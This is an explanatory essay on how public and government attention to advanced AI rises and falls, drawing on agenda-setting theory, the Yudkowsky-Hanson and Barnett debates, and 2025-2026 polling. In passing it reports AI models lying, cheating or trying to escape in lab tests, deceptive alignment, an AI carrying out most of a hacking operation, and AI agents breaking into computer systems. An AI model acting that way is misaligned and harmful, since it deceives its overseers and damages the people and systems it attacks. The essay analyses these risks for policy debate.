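# Public and government attention to advanced AI, and whether broad public engagement helps manage it

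## What is a policy attention cycle?

A policy attention cycle is the rise and fall of public and official interest in a problem, together with the laws, agencies and programmes that governments create during it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a problem can occupy a legislature for a few months and then lose its attention, often without being solved. Attention to artificial intelligence (AI) has risen at least twice. The first of these rises followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Another came in 2025 and 2026, with disputes over data centres, fears about job losses, and AI agents that broke into real computer systems.

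Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the more capable ones that developers aim to build. People who want governments to manage it well disagree about whom to address. Broad public engagement tries to inform, mobilise or consult the general public through means such as petitions, advertising campaigns and citizens' assemblies. Expert advocacy addresses officials, legislators and specialists without mobilising the public; a typical example is a private briefing for a committee's staff. Which approach works better depends partly on how long attention lasts and how it turns into policy.

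### Opinion, salience and agenda

People often use "public concern" to mean both opinion, which is what people think about an issue, and salience, which is how much weight they give it when they vote or act. Both differ from the policy agenda, which is the short list of problems officials are seriously working on at a given time.

Suppose 80% of a district's 100,000 voters favour a rule that would make AI developers test their systems before release, but only 1% of voters will choose a candidate on that issue. If that 1% divides the same way as the whole district, the local legislator can expect to gain 800 votes by backing the rule and lose 200. She won her seat by 5,000 votes, the district's hospital is about to close, and a bill would take her months of committee work, so she does not introduce one. Her colleagues make the same calculation, and nobody introduces a bill even though polls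 correctly show that most voters want the rule. If the share who vote on the issue rises to 10% while nobody changes their mind about the rule, she can expect to gain 8,000 votes and lose 2,000. That net gain of 6,000 is larger than her majority, so the bill becomes worth her time.

Salience is also harder to measure than opinion. The polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, which makes them choose among issues. Scholars often use cruder measures. Lavertu (2013) observed that research on how legislators delegate power tends to rely on newspaper mentions or on signs of interest from Congress and the president, and these measures reflect what matters to politicians rather than to the public.

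An issue can reach the policy agenda with very little public attention. When a matter is complex and few voters follow it, officials and the affected industry tend to settle it among themselves, which political scientists call "board room politics". Technology policy has usually worked this way. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether AI was an exception in the United States. He collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages on AI from members of the public between 2017 and 2019, and 1,477 from Congress. He then sorted them by issue frame, the aspect of AI that a message emphasizes: economic innovation, ethics, or competition with rival countries. Statistical models showed that public attention to AI predicted later attention in Congress, but only when people wrote about AI in general or about its economic side. Public messages about ethics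 had no comparable effect.

Schiff warns that the method can give only limited evidence of causation, and a legislator's tweet is a much smaller step than a bill. The finding on ethics also rests on 413 congressional messages over three years, fewer than three a week, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. Still, the study suggests that whether public attention leads to official attention depends partly on which aspect of the issue people are attending to.

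### Downs's five stages

The best-known account of how attention rises and falls is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs developed while writing about the surge of environmental concern around 1970. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even a crucial one. He thought the public's sense of crisis came less from changes in real conditions than from a regular sequence of rising interest followed by boredom.

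In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public has barely noticed it. Conditions are usually worse during this stage than when the public later notices them. Downs gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people both afraid of the problem and confident that someone can fix it soon. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of assuming that every obstacle can be removed without deep change in society.

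The public then begins to see that solving the problem would take more than money, since many problems come from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Smog, for example, comes from cars, which drivers do not want to give up. In the fourth stage, interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. Meanwhile, a newer problem is usually beginning to alarm the public. The last stage is the post-problem stage, a long period of reduced attention with occasional revivals of interest.

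Downs thought only some problems follow this course. He said those that do generally meet three conditions to some degree, and AI meets some of them more fully than others.

One condition is that most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. For most of his examples, Downs put the sufferers at under 15% of the population, too few to hold the majority's attention. The harms of AI that people can point to now also mostly fall on a minority, such as workers who lose their jobs, families who lose their savings to a cloned voice, and towns that get a data centre they did not want. Job losses across most occupations would change that. A catastrophe caused by AI would hit everyone, but until it happens nobody lives with it from day to day. On Downs's reasoning, a harm that is still only in the future should hold attention even less well than the suffering of a minority.

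He also expected an issue to fade when the arrangements behind it bring large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. AI meets this condition more clearly than the others. Developers and investors profit from it, and many ordinary users like what it does for them. Governments value it too. Schiff describes a remarkable agreement between America's two parties that losing the AI contest to China would threaten the country's economy and security. Any serious restraint on AI therefore takes away benefits that people know they have.

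The remaining condition is that the problem lacks exciting qualities, or has lost them. When television stopped showing riots every night, interest in their causes fell sharply. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, quotes Downs's explanation that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment". AI does not currently meet this condition, because new systems and incidents keep arriving, and each can renew public alarm. But audit standards and reporting duties are dull, so AI could stay in the headlines for years while interest in the rules for it fades.

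Together, the conditions suggest that public interest in governing AI should fall after each peak, once people see what restraint would require them to give up, but should revive more often than interest in poverty did. Simonpoli adds that pressure for change is easier to sustain when the public can direct its anger at a small group, as climate campaigners do with fossil fuel companies. A handful of AI companies could become such a target, although many of the people who might blame them are also their customers.

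This pattern is only a tendency. Downs based it on his impressions of one country rather than on measurements, and the qualifier "to some degree" allows for a lot of variation.

### How attention becomes law

Downs said much more about the public than about governments. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon studied the government side, asking why some problems get onto its agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes his framework as having three "streams" that run through a political system largely independently of each other. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as problems for government to solve. In the policy stream, analysts, officials and academics work out proposals, and the strongest of these are thought through and feasible before anyone urgently needs them. The politics stream includes elections, changes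 of office, lobbying and shifts in the public mood.

A policy window is a short period when a law can pass because a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. A window can be opened by a crisis or by a policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for a person or group that invests time and reputation in joining a proposal to a problem when the politics allow it. The framework implies that alarm alone achieves little. If an AI system causes a serious accident and nobody has a workable bill, legislators may hold hearings, promise action and move on before anyone drafts one.

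Many proposals reach the agenda but never become law. Signé describes a later refinement by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who distinguish an "agenda window", in which problem and proposal come together, from a "decision window", in which the proposal has to get past vetoes and party discipline and win enough votes. Other work that Signé reviews finds that proposals have better prospects when they are affordable, fit prevailing norms and face little organised opposition. Rules for advanced AI will often face substantial organised opposition.

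Most policy hardly changes in most years, although Kingdon's account makes it sound fluid. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this with punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policy stays stable for long periods and then shifts abruptly. The stability comes from a policy monopoly, a settled group of actors and institutions that controls both how an issue is defined and who has access to the decisions. While AI is treated as an innovation issue, for example, science and commerce officials can handle it quietly with the companies. If it becomes an issue of employment or public safety, unions, labour committees and security agencies have a claim to take part, and the old arrangement may break down quickly. Advocates can hasten this by "venue shopping", which means taking the issue to the most sympathetic forum, such as a state legislature when the federal one is blocked.

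A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. Accidents and disasters often have this effect. Kingdon used the term more loosely, to include a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience, but Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad. The release of ChatGPT was sudden and very visible, but in itself it was a product launch and not a disaster, so it is a focusing event only in Kingdon's looser sense. The agent break-ins of 2026 come much closer to meeting the strict definition.

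In an earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Thomas Birkland (1998) reports that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field and can lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups try to widen the issue after an event, while others try to contain it. A focusing event does not automatically open a policy window. In Signé's summary of Birkland's work, much depends on whether the public already cared about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. An AI incident whose cause only specialists can follow is therefore less likely to open a policy window.

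### What remains when attention has passed

Downs thought that the cycle has lasting effects, though he is often remembered as a pessimist. He wrote that institutions and programmes created at the peak "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has turned elsewhere. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s for the War on Poverty and which still existed when he wrote. A problem that has been through the cycle also gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered.

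Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and grouped them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak in activity during or just after the height of public concern. In the five areas for which they report a comparison, activity fell after the peak decade but remained on average 66% higher than before it.

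Results vary widely around the average. Welfare never had more than 13% of its recorded changes in any decade before its 1960s peak, and had 28% in the period after. Transportation rose only from about 17% to 19%, which could be entirely because the paper's "1970s" run to mid-1982. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was about as active afterwards as before. Defence peaked because of a world war, which is hardly the kind of surge in public interest Downs had in mind. A reorganised agency may also go on doing exactly what it did before. The evidence supports the claim that attention often, rather than "almost always", leaves behind lasting government activity, in amounts that vary a lot.

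Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs does not make clear whether the public discovers the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If it does so before, interest may collapse with nothing enacted. If after, an agency already exists with a budget, and its staff and clientele have reasons to defend it.

The other theories imply different aftermaths. In Kingdon's account, a proposal that misses its window must wait until the streams meet again, so the useful work in quiet years is drafting proposals. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a successful shift to lead to a new period of stability, with a new group in control of the issue. Birkland's findings suggest that an event has little lasting effect by itself, and that the outcome depends largely on the groups it mobilised and on how hard their opponents work to contain it.

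Some evidence suggests that laws are hard to undo once adopted. *How long do policy changes matter*, a forum post summarising a paper on referendum outcomes, reports that policies persist so strongly that they may be more likely to become irrelevant through technological change than to be repealed. Persistence was somewhat weaker where public interest could be expected to grow after the vote.

The timing of attention is unusually important for advanced AI because the technology changes within months, while a statute often takes longer to draft, pass and bring into force. A rule written at the peak of attention will describe the systems of that time, and it may still be in force when they are obsolete. If attention comes late, companies and users will already have formed habits and made investments around systems that no rule covers.

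## Will the public and governments notice advanced AI in time on their own?

If the public and governments will notice advanced AI in time on their own, campaigns to raise attention are mostly wasted effort. People who study AI risk used to expect that society would hardly react until it was too late. The events of 2023 persuaded some of them that this was wrong, while others think the reaction so far has been too weak to settle the question.

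### A brain in a basement and a missing alarm

In June 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether the first developers of machine intelligence would quickly come to control a large part of the world. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a "brain in a box in a basement". In the scenario recorded in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, a small team of programmers has some deep insights, combines them with published science and works out of sight until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement the AI makes to itself then helps it make the next, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

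He expected one team to pull ahead, partly because he guessed that the field needed only about ten more major insights. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human ones, yet chimpanzees take no part in the economy, so he thought a modest change in design might carry one project past a threshold that its rivals had not reached. The winning team's AI could also think much faster than people. If it ran a million times faster than a human brain, it would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds.

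On these assumptions, the public has almost nothing to react to before the threshold, because the AI does little that anyone outside the basement would notice. The world then has perhaps weeks to respond once the threshold is crossed.

Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. These votes are weak evidence, since there were twenty fewer in the second count. Although Hanson doubted a sudden takeover, a commenter on his account of the debate says he separately argued that governments would be too stupid to notice early AI in time. Another commenter asked whether that included the intelligence agencies whose job is to look for it.

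In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky gave a different reason for expecting inaction. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that people in company hold back more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire.

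A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody loses face by walking out. Yudkowsky argued that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because every sign of its approach is open to argument. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could reasonably conclude that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. They could conclude the same about Go when a program mastered it.

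Yudkowsky also did not think experts could sound the alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people doing the work misjudged it so badly, people who knew less had little chance. Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked when every occupation could be automated gave a 50% chance within 121 years. He took this as a sign that they had no real model of progress. A commenter suggested that the second group, who had first put dates on a series of increasingly difficult jobs, may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.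 Under either explanation, the forecasts are too unreliable to serve as an alarm.

The argument that there will be no fire alarm for AGI is good, but it was aimed at researchers who were putting off safety work until AGI looked close. It applies less to governments, which rarely wait for unanimity. One of Kingdon's policy windows can open while experts still disagree about how near AGI is, so there could be plenty of regulation without a fire alarm.

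### Barnett's case that society will respond

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and on the day Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. He thought many stories about AI catastrophe relied on a usually unstated "assumption of an inattentive humanity", and that recent events had shown this assumption to be false.

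In Barnett's argument, AI capabilities grow continuously and noticeably over years, and companies deploy each generation widely because it is profitable. People therefore live for some time with systems that are powerful but not yet catastrophic. They see what the systems can do, and researchers can study how they fail. Barnett then assumes that governments will treat AI much as they have treated earlier powerful technologies. People naturally care about not being killed, and officials often listen to informed experts, so he expects rules to arrive by default and to become stricter and broader as the systems improve and public fear grows.

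Barnett cited the events of 2023 as evidence. Besides the order and the summit, they included a congressional hearing, heavy media coverage, an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and a statement by leading AI scientists that mentioned extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects, so he expected a much larger response once AI was changing people's lives.

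Because he expected substantial regulation to come anyway, Barnett advised advocates to focus less on getting more of it and more on making it good. His cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned people from bypassing digital locks even where they infringed no copyright, and some critics think it discouraged research that would have made computers more secure. Barnett feared hasty rules of this kind more than neglect, and he preferred nuanced, expert-guided work to broad public campaigns.

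He also forecast a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulated world or use a second AI as a lie detector.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is the phrase "by default". He wrote that the timing of the 2023 reaction pointed to impressive language models as the main cause, rather than a special push by effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most useful ways of doing good and has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk. But organisations worried about AI risk had arranged two of his examples of an unprompted response, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Critics said at the time that the people who had spent years on AI risk deserved much of the credit. When one critic pointed out that his forecast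 did not separate what would happen with and without such people, Barnett answered that predicting a world without them had little value, since they would almost certainly intervene. That is a fair answer from a forecaster, but someone deciding whether to fund a public campaign needs to know what would happen without it.

People can also expect regulation without wanting a lot of it. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he started in 2020, Barnett described himself as more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation.

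### Sleepwalk bias

Barnett was building on an idea from Stefan Schubert, a philosopher then active in the same circles. Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) proposed that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. He called this sleepwalk bias. Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution, and forecasters of resource shortages and of the Y2K computer bug made similar mistakes. Schubert argued that most of these cases might well have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted.

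He saw two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. People also blur the difference between a prediction, which states what will happen, and a warning, which states what will happen unless somebody acts. A forecaster who says "there will be a disaster" frightens people more than one who adds "unless we prevent it", so the gloomier wording can be useful even though it is a worse forecast.

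A 2022 scenario by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn shows what Schubert had in mind. Someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't see one as a sign that many worse ones are coming. Deaths from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would alarm them much more. People are also less likely to get bored, in the way Downs described, when a problem keeps growing.

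Still, the bias is hard to measure. Schubert listed disasters that did not happen, and a commenter replied with some that did despite warnings, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. Nobody in the exchange had a representative sample of past warnings, which they would need to show that forecasters err more often in one direction. Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to lower an estimate of risk. He added that an optimistic forecast can also defeat itself if it leads people to stop working on the problem.

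### Three ways the response could fail

**A jump in capability.** Barnett's argument depends on dangerous AI arriving gradually enough for institutions to keep up. One critic thought the shift from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it would most likely take months, with weeks second most likely and years third. A few months would leave time for hearings and emergency orders, but rarely enough to pass a law. Barnett's position partly accounts for this, because companies deploy useful systems first. A jump would therefore hit a society that already had some rules and had begun to worry, unlike the one in the basement story.

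Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also argue that visible harm may not grow in step with danger. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, public alarm could track everyday harms quite closely and still be a poor guide to the largest risk.

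Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that the COVID-19 pandemic was a practice run for AI. A "warning shot" is an event that reveals a danger while there is still time to act. After a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments could have banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or lethal in order to study them. Few scientists do this research and no large industry depends on it, yet no global ban followed. Restricting AI would mean opposing far stronger economic interests with a more abstract argument.

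Several people replied that one case proves little, because the same government can be competent at one task and hopeless at another. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons and destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons. But another participant recalled a researcher's finding that bans come easily when few people want what is being banned. Chemical weapons had limited military use by the time states gave them up. Many people want AI, so the successes that come to mind are mostly easier cases than AI would be.

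*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) describes how alarm can turn into support for more AI. In 2025 the developer Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation in which its model, Claude, had done most of the work autonomously. The company publicly defended its continued release of such models by saying that the same abilities were crucial for defending against attacks. This may well be true, but it also means that a frightening incident can lead to more spending on AI and no limit on its development.

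Barnett's critics also worried about the technical quality of regulation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, did not expect governments to adopt safety tests that would catch deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. Barnett answered that researchers could demonstrate such deception in the laboratory, that evidence would build up if the problem proved hard, and that regulators would adapt. He admitted that alignment (getting an AI to do what its developers intend) might be too difficult for any normal amount of regulation, though he saw no strong evidence that it was. Much of his disagreement with the pessimists is about whether alignment is that difficult, since rules that improve by trial and error will be enough if the early errors are survivable.

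In Barnett's account, the public reacts to the AI it can see, but developers have better systems before anyone else does. Yudkowsky gives the historical example of the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942, when outsiders could still have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away. Most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Commercial AI has had milder versions of the same delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, so the company already had a considerably better model when ChatGPT astonished the public in November 2022.

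The faster AI progresses, the further the public and governments fall behind during any delay. Suppose the length of task that a developer's best system can complete doubles every six months, and the developer keeps each new system to itself for six months. Outsiders then see a system that can handle tasks only half as long as the best one can. If AI speeds up AI research until the doubling takes one month, the same six-month delay means the best system can handle tasks 64 times as long as the one outsiders see. Legislation adds further delay. At the original pace, a law that takes two years to pass will come into force when released systems can handle tasks 16 times as long as those that prompted it, and unreleased systems 32 times as long.

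The public also sees little of one large AI system in use in 2026, in this case because of secrecy. The US military began developing the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help choose targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and adding language models made it five times faster again. Some figures like these have become public, but the full extent of the system's use has not. The people who do see it have little reason to object, because from their side it is a great success. Maven is a military application rather than a frontier model awaiting release, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead AI developers are. But it shows that AI can change an important institution for years without voters having much to react to.

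Barnett's side can reasonably reply that commercial pressure keeps the delay between building a system and releasing it short, because a company that spends billions on training has to sell something and loses business to rivals if it waits. That pressure would weaken if a system became more valuable doing research inside the company than it was on sale. A commenter on the 2011 debate observed that the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and that even four years would be a very long lead in AI. Governments could learn about unreleased systems sooner by requiring developers to report on them, but officials would already have to know to ask.

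### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's scenario of a small hidden team building powerful AI in a basement has held up worst. The leading systems come from companies that raise tens of billions of dollars and build data centres large enough to provoke local disputes. His defenders say that the 2011 debate was about how few insights a powerful AI would need, and that he kept this separate from the question of who would build it. That is fair, but the scenario was wrong about the small hidden team, which was what made public inattention so likely.

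Some of his 2017 forecasts have also failed. He thought there was a significant chance that AGI would show little visible sign until an event equivalent to Hiroshima, but anyone with a phone has been able to see signs since late 2022. He expected a Hollywood film, unrelated to real progress, to set off any general panic. Instead, a product that worked unusually well set off the first wave. He also thought prestigious heads of AI laboratories would still be dismissing talk of catastrophe, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023.

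His central claim, that no sign would settle the matter, has held up much better. He had noted that sceptical scientists would believe AGI was near when an AI seemed smart in conversation. Chatbots now seem that smart to many users, yet experts still disagree about how close AGI is. People have reacted strongly to AI without agreeing on what it means, and neither side described that combination very clearly in advance.

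In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the world had met the warning signs with "a collective shrug". They meant laboratory tests in which models had lied, cheated or tried to escape, and they predicted that it would not be news when AIs tried a little harder. The agent break-ins of 2026 did make the news and helped bring about a second wave of attention, much as Schubert would have expected. But other events have drawn less notice or remain unclear. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, for instance, nobody initially confirmed whether AI had played a part.

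Barnett was right that people would notice AI while it was still fairly harmless, and that governments would take it up. He also expected rules to tighten as systems improved, and the record on that is mixed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with duties for developers of the most capable models. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, even though AI had become far more capable since Biden signed it. This counts against the idea that better AI automatically leads to stricter rules, though one reversal does not refute a forecast about the long run.

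Barnett's forecast about deception tests runs to 2035 and is still unresolved. AI could also still jump ahead too fast for outsiders to follow. Barnett expected the gradual, visible progress seen since 2022, but that progress is only weak evidence against a jump, because Yudkowsky's view also allows for years of visible progress before one.

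## How do everyday use and fears for jobs change what people ask of government?

Barnett expected people to want rules once AI was changing their lives, and by 2026 a large part of the population was at least using it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. The research organisation NORC surveyed US adults for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Between April and November 2025, the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38%, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. The share who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45%. A smaller share of firms report using AI, though it rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in the US Census Bureau survey figures available by August 2026.

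Much of this use is light. A February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 24% of American adults used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them at all. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI in some form, but only 23% used it regularly. People also do not feel that they understand AI better than they did. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), 47% said in April 2025 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, and 45% said so in March 2026.

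### Opinion since 2021

In six surveys since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 survey used a longer wording that included the term "computer programs" and gave examples (Pew Research Center, 2026). The change in wording cannot explain the jump, because the first survey with the new wording gave almost the same result as the old one.

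So nearly all of the change came within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The total hardly changed over the next three years as models improved and more people used them, but who was worried did change. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
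|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, though the national total alone would suggest that opinion had settled. Samples of single age groups are small, so a change of a few points could be chance, but the older group's figure has fallen in every survey since 2023. Press coverage has mostly been about the young.

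Fear for jobs has grown more recently. In 2024, 64% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 71% said so in June 2026. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. But most Americans already expected AI to take jobs before they had used anything like ChatGPT. Axios' *Americans are confused about AI* reported a 2021 poll of 2,200 adults by the Stevens Institute of Technology and Morning Consult, in which 71% believed that AI would reduce employment opportunities. That poll asked a different question from Pew's, so the results can't be compared directly.

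Americans are gloomier about AI than people in many other countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but sampling alone cannot explain a difference this large. Wide use of AI evidently does not lead to the same attitudes everywhere, and American polls are a poor guide to what Chinese citizens want from their government.

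### The polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that about half said the same about innovation and slightly fewer about competition with China.

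Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63% already said so in February, so the 64% was not a sudden reaction to the summer's news of AI agents breaking into computer systems. Pew also let people say they were not sure, which 16% did, so the two polls don't make a proper trend.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A question about threats invites people to agree, so the figure means little by itself. But fewer voters saw a threat to workers from causes that American politicians have blamed for decades: competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%).

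ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's account in The Pulse of NH, reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Far more called it extremely bad (17%) than extremely good (2%). Asked about possible consequences of AI's growth, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 33% of human extinction. Only 13% saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs. Two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and two-thirds opposed building new data centres.

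In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI development altogether, while many wanted to slow it down. Yet most of the same people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They may want every country to slow down while the United States stays ahead, or they may not have considered the two answers together. Supporters and opponents of stricter rules can both cite this poll accurately.

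### Good for me, bad for society

In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Since 57% thought it was bad for society, at least 8% of adults must think AI is bad for society but not for them. Other polls show a wider difference. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which half of voters called AI good in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society.

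Jobs show the same pattern. In October, 84% of voters saw a threat to American workers. In June, about half of adults had told Reuters and Ipsos that they feared AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The two polls covered different groups, and a "threat" may be milder than a lost job. Even so, the gap of more than 30 points suggests that many people expect the job losses to affect other households.

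One possible explanation is that people judge AI's effect on themselves from experience and its effect on society from the news, which reports harms such as break-ins more readily than benefits such as well-written emails. If so, their judgement about society is the less reliable one, and officials who follow it will overreact.

But AI could also help almost every user individually while harming them as a group. Suppose ten translators in a town each handle ten documents a week, and a chatbot lets each of them handle twenty. Each is right to use it, because anyone who refuses will be slower than the rest. If lower prices raise demand from 100 documents a week to 120, the town now needs only six translators. Before the layoffs, all ten could truthfully say that AI helps them and is bad for their trade. None of them can fix this by using AI less, so they have a much better reason to ask for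 government action than a frightening headline would give them. If pollsters ask only whether AI is good or bad, they can't tell how many people reason this way.

Stephanie Stewart, a junior high school science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She is also deeply worried about its effects on children, and complained that the government was letting companies do whatever they want. These views don't conflict, because finding AI useful for teaching doesn't settle whether it harms children.

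An issue can affect how people vote even if it hasn't hurt them personally. Political scientists have found since the late 1970s that American voters respond more to how they think the national economy is doing than to their own finances. If AI works the same way, the belief that it harms workers in general could affect votes more than the number of people it has put out of work.

### Does using AI make people less worried?

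People who have never used AI think worse of it. In March 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use it but had never tried it themselves. The dislike may well come first, since people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it, so wider use might not calm the public.

Even if use caused the difference, it would change national opinion slowly. YouGov's figures imply that roughly 39% of people who had used AI expected negative effects, against about 61% of those who had not. NORC found that the share of people who had never used AI fell by 13 points during 2025. If those new users had all adopted the average opinion of existing users, the national share expecting negative effects would have dropped by only about three points, which a few bad news stories could easily cancel.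 Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were in fact using AI more while their views of it soured.

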